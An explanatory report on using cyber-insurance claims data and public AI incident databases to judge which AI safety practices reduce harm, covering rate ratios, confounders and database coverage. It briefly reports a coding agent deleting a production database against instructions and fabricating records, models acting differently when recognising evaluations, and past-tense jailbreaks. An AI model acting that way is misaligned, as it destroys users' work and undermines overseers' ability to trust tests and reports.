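# Using loss and incident data to judge which AI safety practices reduce harm

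## What it takes to show that a safety practice reduces harm

AI safety practices are the things companies do to keep AI systems from causing harm. Developers, the companies that build AI models, may test a model before releasing it. Deployers, the organisations that use a model, may add their own checks, such as a bank having an employee approve each payment its AI system proposes. Companies adopt these practices because experts recommend them, because a customer or regulator asks, or because they seem sensible. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, evidence on their real-world effectiveness remains limited, partly because few organisations report incidents. An incident here is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, whether or not anyone paid for the harm.

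Cybersecurity has had the same problem for longer. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) describes policymakers who cannot tell which interventions reduce harm most and rely on intuition and anecdote instead. Cyber insurers, however, have records that let them try to find out, by comparing the losses of firms that use a given security control (the cyber equivalent of a safety practice) with those of firms that don't.

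Suppose a company starts to require human approval for every payment and has two incidents in the following year. To tell whether the approvals reduced harm, we would need to know how many incidents the company would have had that year without them. Nobody can observe that, so we have to use other companies that don't require approvals as a substitute. Most of the difficulty in showing that a practice reduces harm comes from this substitution.

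### What an insurer's records contain

An insurance policy is a promise to pay for certain losses during a fixed period, usually a year, in return for a price called the premium. A firm that wants cover against hacking first fills in an application with questions about its controls, such as whether it keeps backups or requires employees to log in with a code as well as a password (multi-factor authentication). An underwriter assesses the application for the insurer and decides whether to offer a policy and at what premium. If the firm suffers a loss during the year, it asks the insurer to pay by filing a claim.

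At the end of the year, the insurer therefore knows both which controls a firm said it used and what the firm then lost. Its records also include firms that lost nothing. A collection of news stories about hacks leaves those firms out, so we can't use it to tell whether a control is less common among victims than among other firms.

Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) shows how to link data on safety practices to data on losses. The insurance broker matched clients' answers to a questionnaire of several hundred questions with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, its analysts divided the probability of a claim among firms that answered "no" by the probability among firms that answered "yes", and called the result signal strength. A ratio above 1 favours the control, because it means that firms without it were more likely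 to have a claim. Insurance Portal's *Cyber security controls to implement to respond quickly to attacks* reports that a 2025 follow-up again linked controls to the likelihood of a claim.

These records can be wrong or incomplete. Applicants often answer questionnaires incorrectly, whether by misunderstanding or on purpose, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on how insurers could cover AI systems. Claims also arrive late, sometimes well after the policy year has ended, so an early count will be too low.

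### Frequency, severity and the rate ratio

Insurance has old and fairly settled terms for this comparison. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for actuaries, defines exposure as the basic unit of risk behind a premium. In home insurance that is one house insured for one year; in US insurance for workplace injuries it is usually a hundred dollars of annual payroll. Frequency is the number of claims divided by the number of exposures. Severity is the total loss divided by the number of claims. In the book's example, 2,000,000 exposures produce 100,000 claims that cost $300 million, which gives a frequency of 5% and a severity of $3,000. Multiplying the two gives the average loss per exposure, $150.

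To judge a practice, an analyst works out the frequency separately for firms with it and firms without it, and divides:

$$\text{rate ratio} = \frac{\text{claims with the practice} \,/\, \text{exposure with the practice}}{\text{claims without the practice} \,/\, \text{exposure without the practice}}$$

If 1,000 firms use a practice and 1,000 don't, and all are insured for one year, the firms with the practice might file 20 claims and the others 40. The claim frequencies are then 2% and 4%, and the rate ratio is 0.02 / 0.04 = 0.5, meaning that firms with the practice filed half as many claims. Marsh McLennan's signal strength is the inverse of this ratio, so the same data would give 2.

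Total loss also depends on the size of each claim. Suppose the practice mostly prevents small incidents, so that the remaining claims average $300,000, compared with $100,000 for firms without the practice. The firms with the practice then lose $6 million in total and the others lose $4 million, even though the rate ratio is still 0.5.

### Five requirements

A ratio like this is easy to compute, and it is only worth something if five things are in place.

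1. A defined practice. "Human oversight" can mean an employee who approves every payment, or one who reads a sample of transcripts on Fridays. If both companies tick the same box, the ratio averages two practices and describes neither. Marsh McLennan's analysts ran into a version of this. Where a question offered a range of answers they had to pick a cut-off, in one case 75%, and count everything below it as a "no".

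2. A defined harm. Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had made up, a case Trout and colleagues cite. Other chatbots have presumably made up policies that no customer ever acted on. A company that counts every false answer will look far worse than one that counts only court orders, even if the two run identical systems. Practices that help people notice harm add a further twist: a company that starts keeping logs will find incidents it used to miss, and its count may go up while the harm goes down.

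3. A measure of exposure. In the example above, suppose the firms with the practice ran 500,000 AI tasks during the year and the firms without it ran 1,000,000. Both groups then had 40 claims per million tasks, and the apparent benefit is gone. Trout and colleagues call revenue and headcount crude proxies for this reason and would rather measure AI usage directly. Counts of incidents alone can't be repaired in this way. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) surveys 52 public incidents with AI agents and language models and classes 40 as fully preventable. That is a judgement about each case, perhaps a good one, but with no tally of the systems that ran without incident it cannot yield a frequency.

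4. A fair comparison group. Firms that adopt a practice differ from those that don't, and a difference that also affects harm is a confounder. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies of security controls, offers the case of financial firms, which invest in the best controls and still suffer many attacks because attackers go after them. Set banks beside bakeries and good security looks dangerous. Woods and Böhme, in *SoK*, use a causal model of cyber risk to show how simple statistical relationships go wrong. Insurers can also remove the comparison group themselves. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, argue that AI vendors will adopt safeguards because insurers demand them. If every insurer demands the same one, no insured firm is left without it.

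5. Enough events. Two claims against four also gives a ratio of 0.5, but a single extra claim among the adopters moves it to 0.75. With 20 against 40, one extra claim moves it only to 0.525.

### The practices at issue

Most developers' practices apply to the model before release or to how people get access to it. In pre-release testing, a "red team" of people or programs attacks the model, for example by trying to get it to help a novice make a biological weapon. Misuse filters are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block some of them, such as a request for working malware. In a staged release, a few users get the model first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, so that defenders had time to patch before access widened. Developers also protect the model's weights, the numbers that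 make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's filters. The safety framework of the technology company G42, for example, requires encryption and access controls that involve several parties for its higher-risk models.

Deployers mostly work with agents, AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. Their practices determine what an agent can access and who monitors it. The simplest practice is to limit access. Trout and colleagues recount how a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database after its user had told it to freeze all changes, and then generated about 4,000 fake records. An agent with no permission to write to that database could not have deleted it. Human approval means that a person must approve an action before the agent takes it, much as a bank employee releases each payment. Logging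 keeps a record of every action, preferably somewhere the agent cannot edit, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. An incident response plan specifies who switches the agent off and how to restore the last good version.

A rate ratio compares how often incidents occur, so it can miss practices that only make incidents less severe. For example, a response plan shortens the outage after a database is lost but doesn't prevent the loss. Marsh McLennan's analysts studied only controls they expected to affect frequency, and left out backups and incident response planning. An analyst who tested AI response plans on claim counts alone would probably find no benefit and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the plans don't reduce harm.

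### Many deployers, few developers

Deployers are a good deal like a cyber insurer's clients. Thousands of companies run customer-service agents, some with human approval and some without, and an insurer that covered enough of them could compare the two groups' claims. But these companies buy their models from the same few suppliers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of the market for business access to such models, according to figures that Trout and colleagues cite. A fault in one model could therefore produce 40 claims in a week that together provide little more information than a single event.

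The problem is different for developers and seems harder, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. That is too few to compare a large group that uses a practice with a large group that doesn't. Comparing customers of the same developer doesn't work either, because when a developer tightens its misuse filter, all its customers usually get the new filter together. An analyst can still compare a developer before and after the change, or compare it with a rival. But new models, users and methods of attack arrive in the meantime, and any of these could account for a difference. Comparing rivals is also difficult because developers tend to adopt practices together. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for example, 16 of them committed to publish safety frameworks and manage risk throughout development.

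Developers have many conversations to study. A developer could switch on a new filter for a random half of its users and compare conversations with and without it, instead of comparing companies. For common harms, this might quickly show whether the filter reduces harm. It would not help much with the theft of model weights, which might not happen to any company for years.

### Test results and outcomes

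Developers publish many numbers about their safeguards, most of them from tests. If a misuse filter blocks 99% of the attacks in a test set, that does not show that it reduces harm in use. Attackers can try again, and if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, which probably helps attackers, since people learn which wordings work and share them. Researchers have got past safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Blocking a request also does not necessarily prevent harm, because the person may only have been curious or may have gone to another model.

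*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes a test of whether Cyber Essentials, a set of basic controls promoted by the British government, protects companies. Researchers invented four firms, drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from a list of ten thousand, and found that 137 could affect the firms. The controls wholly or partly mitigated 98.5% of those. This result may overstate the protection real firms get, because the exercise assumed that firms install patches promptly, which many don't. The random sample also differs from what firms face, since attackers exploit only about 5% of known vulnerabilities, the ones worth the effort. Measured effects can also be smaller for whole organisations than for single accounts. Multi-factor authentication did very well in studies of Microsoft and Google accounts, but much less well in Marsh McLennan's comparison of firms.

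AI systems pose a further problem because they may behave differently when tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models increasingly recognise some tasks as evaluations and act differently on them. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored nearly the same on standard tests as more reliable models.

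Trout and colleagues make a serious case for using test scores in pricing until loss data mature. They point out that the length of task an agent can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months, so loss data from two years ago describe systems that hardly anyone still runs, whereas a test examines the system being insured. Trout and several co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops standards and audits for this market, so they have an interest in the proposal. For pricing, test scores may well be the best anyone can use at present. But they can substitute for loss data only if deployments that score well go on to have lower losses, and Trout and colleagues list "which evaluation methods are most predictive" among the things insurers have yet to learn.

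## What cyber insurers learned about authentication, backups and other controls

In October 2012, participants at a US Department of Homeland Security roundtable on cyber insurance expected insurers to find out which security controls work. This was reasonable, because insurers pay when controls fail and see the losses of many firms. But more than ten years passed before Marsh McLennan published a comparison of controls based on claims data, which it called an industry first.

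From 2019, ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt a firm's files and demand money to unlock them, became so frequent and expensive that some organisations found it almost impossible to buy cover. Marsh McLennan's specialists named 12 controls that firms should have, including multi-factor authentication, tested backups and a rehearsed incident response plan. Insurers could turn away a firm that lacked any of them. These lists then rested on expert opinion. Insurers had therefore pushed many firms to adopt the controls well before analysts compared firms with and without them.

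### Marsh McLennan's 2023 comparison

Marsh McLennan matched its clients' questionnaires with a claims database that also holds notices of circumstances, in which a policyholder tells its insurer about an event that has not caused an insured loss. The analysts counted these notices along with the claims, so their outcome includes some near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). The combined rate of claims and notices was 9.6% for the year.

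The analysis used yes-or-no answers to test each control separately, without accounting for a firm's other controls. These ten questions had the highest signal strength, a ratio that exceeds 1 when firms without a control have more events than firms with it.

| Control | Signal strength | Firms that reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening: tools that enforce secure settings on all systems | 5.58 | 96% |
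| Privileged access management: software that controls administrator rights on employees' computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced endpoint security: software that looks for attacks on laptops and other devices | 2.23 | 82% |
| A security operations centre that monitors for unauthorised access | 2.19 | 88% |
| A target of 7 days for patching high-severity vulnerabilities | 2.19 | 24% |
| Simulated phishing emails to staff at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
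| Network intrusion detection | 1.67 | 88% |
| A target of 7 days for patching critical vulnerabilities | 1.57 | 53% |
| Opening email attachments in isolation before delivery | 1.56 | 75% |
| A security operations centre with round-the-clock staff and other advanced capabilities | 1.56 | 85% |

Multiplying these figures would misstate the combined benefit of several controls, because firms that have one control tend to have others. The figure for endpoint security, for example, partly reflects the monitoring and patching that usually come with it.

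Hardening came first "by a wide margin", in Marsh McLennan's words. But 96% of firms reported having it, so the comparison depends on the 4% that did not. Marsh McLennan gave neither the number of firms nor an error range for any of its ratios. If the 9.6% rate applies to the same firms, the published figures imply that about 8% of those with hardening had a claim or notice, against about 45% of those without. If the study had 1,000 firms, 40 would lack hardening and about 18 of those would have had a claim or notice. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true ratios that fit the data) would then run from 3.7 to 8.3. If it had 250 firms, only 10 would lack hardening, and the ratio would be 4.8 if four of them had a claim or notice and 6.3 if five did.

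One kind of configuration tool is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 8% and 45%. A firm that could not enforce settings on its own computers in 2021 probably lacked much else, and the ratio for hardening includes the effect of those other gaps.

The results for the two patching questions support the same conclusion. Fast patching had a weaker signal for critical vulnerabilities (1.57) than for the next tier down (2.19), although one would expect it to matter most for critical ones because they are the most dangerous. Only 24% of firms aimed to patch the lower tier within a week. Firms with that target presumably have large, well-run IT departments, which may account for some of the apparent benefit of fast patching.

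Incident rates also differed by industry. Educational organisations had a rate of 18.8%, compared with 7.0% in manufacturing, and only 16% of them managed administrator rights with the software in the table, compared with 35% of manufacturers. Marsh McLennan attributes the high rate in education to the sector's slow adoption of controls. But if attackers find educational organisations easier or more attractive targets for other reasons, then part of the difference in incident rates between organisations with and without the software is due to industry, not the software.

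Multi-factor authentication is missing from the table, although the questionnaire had three questions about it. Requiring it for all remote logins had a signal strength of 1.25, compared with 0.85 for administrator accounts and 0.84 for the most sensitive data. A signal strength of 0.85 means that firms requiring it for administrator accounts were about 18% more likely to have an event. Marsh McLennan sensibly treats this as no discernible effect, but the 1.25 then deserves the same caution.

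Firms that answered yes to all three questions did better, with a combined signal strength of 1.44. Marsh McLennan concludes that authentication works only when a firm applies it broadly. That may well be true, but if the analysts compared these firms with all the others, the results also imply that firms that protected administrator accounts but left a gap elsewhere had more events than firms that did not protect administrator accounts at all. Partial authentication is unlikely to be worse than none. The pattern could instead come from chance, or from firms that had started to install authentication because attackers had already hit them.

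### The 2025 follow-up

Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) announced the results of a second study. Its most surprising finding was that firms that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event than firms that don't. The analysts had not tested response planning in 2023 because they didn't expect it to affect how often events occur.

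Marsh McLennan suggests that rehearsals expose weaknesses, which firms then fix. Firms that rehearse may also simply be better run, or they may remove intruders within an hour, which often leaves them with nothing material to report. Comparing firms that rehearse with firms that don't cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Accounts differ on where response planning ranks. The announcement on Marsh McLennan's website puts it fifth, behind hardening, endpoint detection and response (software that spots attacks on individual devices and helps stop them), logging and monitoring, and staff training. The copy Marsh McLennan distributed through Business Wire leaves out hardening and puts response planning fourth. Recamara's *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims* repeats the fourth-place ranking, while Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls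 That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) lists response planning first. Fifth seems most likely, given how well hardening did in 2023.

The size of the effect matters more than the rank. A 13% lower probability corresponds to a signal strength of about 1.15, less than the 1.44 for full authentication two years earlier. The 2025 analysts may have measured something slightly different, or firms may have become more alike. According to Risk & Insurance, the share of firms with endpoint detection rose from 82% to 91% between the two studies, and the share with multi-factor authentication reached 90% to 100%. It also reports that the share for patching critical vulnerabilities rose from 53% to 89%, but the 2023 figure counted only firms that aimed to patch within seven days, while the later one seems to count firms with any target.

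With so few firms left that lacked a control, the analysts compared degrees of use instead. Each additional 25% of workstations and laptops with endpoint detection went with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach, Marsh McLennan found. If those steps compound, a firm with full coverage would be about 27% less likely to have a breach than one with 25% coverage. Firms whose authentication resists phishing were 9% less likely to have a breach than firms with weaker forms. (A code sent by text message is weak in this sense, because an attacker can trick an employee into typing it on a fake website.)

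Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) gives further examples from the same study. Endpoint software worked better when firms let it block attacks, and up-to-date, realistic training mattered more than frequent training. An AI insurer could similarly ask what proportion of an agent's payments a person approves and how long the approver spends on each, since asking only whether there is human approval will soon stop distinguishing applicants.

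### Claims reports from three insurers

The insurers Coalition, At-Bay and Resilience publish regular reports on their own claims, but their figures are hard to compare. Coalition's claims rate rose 3% in 2025 to 1.54%, while its average claim fell 19% to $116,000, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). At-Bay's claims frequency also rose, by 7%, but its average claim increased to a record $221,000, according to its *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026). Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) gives a frequency of 45.9 claims per 100 policies, about 30 times Coalition's.

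Part of the gap arises because Resilience insures companies with average revenue of about $2 billion, and bigger companies have more claims. But the main reason is probably the definition of a claim. Only 3.4% of Resilience's claims in the first half of 2026 had led to a loss when it compiled the figures, or about 1.6 per 100 policies, though more of the recent claims may still lead to losses. Another 16.7% of its claims were about wrongful data collection, mostly lawsuits over website trackers, which don't involve hackers. An analyst who tested the effect of authentication on all 45.9 claims per 100 policies would be including many events that authentication could not have prevented.

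These reports mostly describe how attackers got in, rather than comparing firms with and without a control. At-Bay found that attackers got in through virtual private networks (VPNs), which let employees connect to a company's network from outside, in 73% of ransomware attacks in 2025, up from 38% in 2023. At-Bay doesn't give the proportion of its policyholders that run a VPN. If 73% of them did, the share of attacks alone would be no evidence that VPNs add to the risk.

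*State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Sophos, gives a much lower share. Among victims whose attack began with a vulnerability, stolen credentials or password guessing, only 8% said it started in a VPN, and 21% in a firewall. Some of the gap comes from labels, because a third of At-Bay's ransomware claims started with SonicWall devices, which often serve as both firewall and VPN. But Sophos' two categories together still make up only 29%.

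At-Bay comes closest to judging whether a control works in its account of Akira, a criminal group behind more than 40% of its ransomware claims in 2025. About 60% of Akira's victims were breached despite having leading endpoint detection software. The victims that escaped encryption all had managed detection and response, a service in which analysts watch a firm's network around the clock and step in when they see an intruder. Two-thirds of the attacks came at night or on a weekend, when round-the-clock monitoring would plausibly help. At-Bay also reports that no customer of its own monitoring service filed an Akira claim.

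At-Bay leaves out the denominators we would need: how many victims escaped encryption, how many had round-the-clock monitoring and still lost their files, and how many policyholders subscribe to its service. If, for example, 2% subscribed and Akira had 50 victims, we would expect only one subscriber among them even if the service did nothing, and about 36% of the time there would be none. At-Bay sells the service, so it has a strong reason to publish the missing numbers if they are good.

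The controls that would prevent the most losses can change quickly. Akira's campaign against SonicWall devices raised the frequency of ransomware claims by 53% in the second half of 2025, and 86% of the group's victims that year had one of those devices. In Resilience's portfolio, failures at vendors caused 81.5% of losses in the first half of 2024 and 2.3% two years later. Over the same period, the share caused by deceiving people, for example with a fake payment request, rose from 17.7% to 85.3%. A control against vendor failures could have prevented most of the portfolio's losses in the first half of 2024 but very few in the first half of 2026.

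### What eighteen studies have in common

Results that recur across studies are less likely to reflect the quirks of a single insurer or year. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour looked for such results in 11 industry and 7 academic studies that linked controls in real organisations to security outcomes. They extracted 128 variables, each with an estimate of its effect. The studies measured such different things that the raw estimates weren't comparable, so Woods and Seymour grouped similar controls and looked at which ones ranked near the top within each study.

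An organisation's attack surface, meaning everything an attacker can reach, was the strongest predictor of incidents. Firms can reduce some of it by hardening their systems or closing network ports they don't need, but much of it simply reflects their size. In a study of web hosting companies that Woods and Seymour cite, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only 3% more. Another study found that revenue was the best predictor of a claim.

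Patching speed came second. Coalition's policyholders with even one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to file a claim, and those running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely. Insurers also found differences between products. In At-Bay's 2023 data, firms that ran their own Microsoft Exchange email servers had a claim frequency of 0.19%, compared with 0.14% for Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% for Google's. Coalition found that firms with exposed devices from Fortinet, a maker of VPNs, were three times as likely to claim. An AI insurer could compare deployers' claims by model supplier in the same way. Woods and Seymour stop short of recommending that governments endorse or warn against particular products, since the firms that choose a product may differ in other ways.

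The review's main conclusion is that how a firm implements a control matters more than whether it has the control. Patching and managing the attack surface, for example, require continuous work, not a single purchase. The 2025 Marsh McLennan results came after the review and fit this conclusion well, but they are not wholly independent confirmation because an earlier Marsh McLennan study was one of the 18 studies reviewed.

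In a survey of Israeli firms by Gandal and colleagues, which the review includes, 80% of firms without six easy controls reported an attack in the previous year, against 42% of firms with them, a rate ratio of about 0.53. The six controls include strong passwords, two-factor authentication and up-to-date software. We can't tell which of the six accounted for the difference, and the firms themselves reported both their controls and their attacks.

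### The authentication puzzle

Microsoft's researchers found that multi-factor authentication cut the risk of compromise by 99% for individual accounts on the company's business login service, as Woods and Seymour report. Google's researchers found that prompts on a user's device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. Yet Marsh McLennan's figure of 1.44 for whole organisations is a reduction of only about 31%, even for firms that answered yes to all three questions.

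Uneven use could explain some of this. An attacker often needs only one account, and a firm with 1,000 accounts and 95% enrolment still has 50 that aren't enrolled. Firms may not know about the gap. Chuck Norton, a security adviser at Resilience, says all its clients understand that insurers require authentication, but few can confidently say what share of their privileged accounts use it.

Woods and Seymour also point to a difference in attackers. Most accounts at Google or Microsoft face automated attacks, whereas Marsh McLennan's clients tend to be large organisations, which attract criminals patient enough to get around a second login step. For instance, some criminals persuade a phone company to transfer an employee's number to them so that they receive the login codes.

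Many claims also have nothing to do with logins, which may explain more of the gap than either of these. Suppose three in ten claims start with a stolen password. Authentication that prevented every one of them would cut a firm's frequency of claims by 30%, giving a signal strength of 1 / 0.7 = 1.43, about the same as Marsh McLennan's figure. Three in ten is only an assumption, but firms certainly lose money in many other ways. Resilience describes a finance chief who joined what seemed to be a Microsoft Teams meeting, heard AI-generated copies of the voices of the chief executive and a lawyer, and wired the money they asked for, which Resilience later recovered. A second login step wouldn't have helped, but a call to the real chief executive would have.

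The same thing could happen with AI safety practices. A bank's employees might catch 99% of the faulty payments that its AI agent submits for approval. But if most of the bank's AI losses come from bad advice to customers, these checks will hardly reduce the total.

Confounders can bias Marsh McLennan's figure of 1.44 in either direction. Arete, an incident response company, and the research firm Cyentia found that 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. But multi-factor authentication does not restore encrypted files. Woods and Seymour suspect that it is a sign of a mature security programme, and that this maturity helps firms recover. If so, the 1.44 may partly reflect maturity as well, and the true effect could be even smaller. But if the firms that attackers target most are also the most likely to adopt authentication,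 the true effect is larger.

Newer data may not settle how well multi-factor authentication works, because almost no organisations without it are left for comparison. Sophos' *Quantifying ROI* covers 282 claims from 232 organisations, all of which were using multi-factor authentication when they were attacked. This shows that attackers can get past it or around it, but not that it is useless, just as a crash report in which every driver wore a seat belt wouldn't show that seat belts are useless.

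### What backups do, and why claim counts miss it

Backups are copies of data that a firm can use to rebuild its systems after an attack, but they don't keep attackers out. A ransomware victim with excellent backups will usually still file a claim, if only for the cost of investigators and lawyers. In a count of claims, that claim counts the same as one from a victim that lost everything.

Suppose a group of 1,000 firms with backups and a group of 1,000 without them each suffer 20 ransomware attacks in a year, and every victim files a claim. The rate ratio is then 1. Suppose also that an attack stops the business half the time without backups and a quarter of the time with them. In At-Bay's data, ransomware claims averaged $510,000 when they included a payment for business interruption and $168,000 when they didn't. The average claim would then be $339,000 without backups and about $254,000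 with them, and total losses would be $6.8 million without backups and $5.1 million with them.

At-Bay reports that one in three ransomware claims involved business interruption. Combined with its two averages, that implies an overall average of about $282,000, yet At-Bay puts average ransomware severity at $508,000. Perhaps only the overall figure includes an estimate of what open claims will eventually cost. Severity is harder to measure than frequency, partly because claims take time to reach their final cost, a few very large ones dominate the average, and the insurer sees only the part of the loss that it covers. At-Bay's largest business interruption claim was $5 million because that was the policy limit, and the real loss was probably much higher.

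It would still be worth studying how security controls affect the cost of a breach. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) puts the median annual loss from a breach at nearly $3 million, up from $190,000 fifteen years earlier. An IBM study that Woods and Seymour include examined cost directly, comparing the cost of data breaches across 26 factors. Planning and testing incident response was associated with one of the three largest reductions.

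There is little direct evidence on backups. Arete and Cyentia found no statistical difference in the likelihood of paying a ransom between victims that had backups and victims that didn't. But victims that were able to recover paid in 65% of incidents, compared with 84% for the rest, and when they did pay, they paid 38% of the original demand instead of 54%. Woods and Seymour call this second result somewhat tautological, and it is, since firms that can restore their files have less reason to pay for a decryption key. Together, though, the two results suggest that many firms with backups could not restore from them, perhaps because the backups were out of date or the attackers had encrypted them too.

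Such a sample may also leave out the firms that backups helped most. A firm whose backups work might restore its systems over a weekend and never hire an incident response company or file a claim. The victims with backups that Arete did see could then include an unusual number whose backups had failed, and a comparison among victims would understate how much backups help, perhaps badly.

Insurers' recent reports are more favourable to backups, though their evidence is weak. *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (Coalition, 2026) reports that a record 86% of Coalition policyholders hit by ransomware refused to pay in 2025. In its press release, Coalition (2026) takes this as a sign of viable backups and response plans. Resilience found that the share of clients reporting backups that nobody can alter rose from 79.9% to 85.2% in a year, and says this is likely part of why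 extortion claims remain rare. The figure covers only clients that chose to report their controls. Neither insurer compares firms with and without backups, and a rise of about five percentage points would be a small change to have a large effect on extortion claims.

Many criminals now steal data and threaten to publish it, and backups don't protect against that. In Resilience's extortion claims from the first half of 2026, 46% involved theft without encryption, 46% involved both, and 7% involved encryption alone. Coalition found that attacks combining theft and encryption cost $302,000 on average, about twice as much as those with encryption alone.

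Refusals to pay ransoms are an unreliable measure of how well backups work. Resilience says its clients increasingly refuse demands over stolen data because paying doesn't reliably keep the data private, a reason unrelated to the quality of their backups. To isolate the effect of backups, an analyst would have to separate attacks that encrypted files from those that only stole data, and record whether each victim restored its systems and how long that took. For an AI agent that deletes a database, the equivalent measure would be the hours until the deployer had a working copy again. A yes-or-no question about whether the deployer keeps backups would not provide that information.

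### How far to trust the cyber evidence

Woods and Seymour acknowledge that few of the studies they reviewed could show cause and effect. Most compared the odds of an incident in firms with and without a control, and none randomly assigned firms to use one. Woods and Seymour still think the results are useful. We understand why a patched system is harder to break into, and when study after study finds a statistical result that fits such an explanation, it is sensible to act on it. That argument is weaker for AI practices when it is less clear how they would reduce harm, such as publishing a safety framework.

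Researchers have also concentrated on controls that are easy to observe from outside. An internet scan can find open ports or outdated email servers at thousands of firms without their permission, but it can't show whether a firm has ever tested its backups. Evidence on internal controls is therefore much scarcer and comes largely from questionnaires, which contain errors. Woods and Seymour warn against treating a lack of findings about a control as evidence that it doesn't work. Similarly, an outsider can test which prompts a public AI chatbot refuses, but can't see who is able to copy the model's weights.

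Finally, most of the studies came from companies with something to sell. They had no conventional peer review and often omitted details of their methods, including sample sizes. Microsoft and Google studied authentication on their own services, and probably wouldn't have published a finding that it had failed. The bias is less obvious with insurers, though an insurer that links a named product to more claims might worry that the vendor will sue. Woods and Seymour are somewhat reassured that patching and hardening ranked highest, because an IT team can mostly do this work from public guidance and nobody makes much money from recommending it. By contrast, At-Bay's *Performance of email security slips as email-related cyber incidents increase 30%* (2025) names managed detection and response, which At-Bay sells by subscription, as the most effective control against ransomware.

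## Counting harm and exposure with public AI incident databases

A cyber insurer starts with a list of policyholders and sees which of them file claims. Researchers have no comparable public list of the organisations that build or use AI systems, so they mostly have to start with incidents that somebody, usually a journalist, has reported. Several public databases collect these reports.

### The main databases

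Contributors to the AI Incident Database (AIID) submit news articles, legal filings and social media posts, and editors group those about the same event into one incident. The database defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, so near misses and unproven accusations both count. According to its leaderboard, lead editor Daniel Atherton has contributed 902 new incidents, more than half of the total, so the number of incidents recorded would probably fall if he spent less time on it.

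The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses software to find and classify events in news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which led to harm), hazards (which plausibly could have), and unrelated events. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so it may count a lawsuit filed a year after a death as a second incident. The OECD reports around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another, a large discrepancy for anyone studying trends.

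The AIAAIC Repository (for AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. It has the widest scope because it includes controversies and simpler kinds of automation. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label the AIID's entries by risk, cause and severity, and adds no incidents of its own. Nobody has yet validated the labels systematically, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

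*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes AIR, a newer and smaller collection that focuses on AI agents. It includes weaknesses that researchers demonstrated as well as events that hurt someone.

| Database | Source of reports | What it counts | Size in 2026 | What an entry records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Submissions that editors review | Alleged harm or near harm | About 1,600 incidents | Description; alleged developer, deployer and victims; sometimes type of harm and technical cause |
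| AIAAIC | Public sources, selected by hand | Incidents and controversies | At least 1,200 incidents that the AIID lacks | Location, industry, technology, system, impacts |
| OECD AIM | News, sorted by language models | Incidents and hazards | 9,218 incidents, 5,312 hazards | Summary, country, industry, type and severity of harm, people affected |
| MIT tracker | The AIID | Same as the AIID | About 1,600 incidents | Type of risk, cause, severity across 10 kinds of harm |
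| AIR | Security advisories, research, press, other databases | Harm, attempted attacks and demonstrated weaknesses | 487 records | How the agent acted, what triggered it, controls if known, outcome |

The AIM's totals come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Adding up the column would count many incidents more than once. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the duplicates in the AIID, the AIAAIC and the AIM, removed AIM entries without actual harm, and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. The AIM alone supplied 6,129 of them.

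### How a harm becomes an entry

Mengesha and colleagues list six stages that a harm has to pass before it appears in a database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. One of their examples is a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. In Portugal, for example, such a model might turn down a baker who would have repaid her loan.

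The baker sees only a refusal. No single refusal looks wrong, so slow and statistical harms often go undetected. If she does suspect unfairness, she has no reason to think of software and may blame the bank clerk, in which case the harm isn't attributed to the model. Even if she does suspect the model, the harm may go unrecorded because the lender kept no log of the model's scores or replaced the model before anyone looked.

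If one of the lender's own analysts finds the pattern, the lender can fix it quietly and may have legal reasons to do so. Quiet fixes are probably common. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied in detail, the companies involved had reported fewer than 2%.

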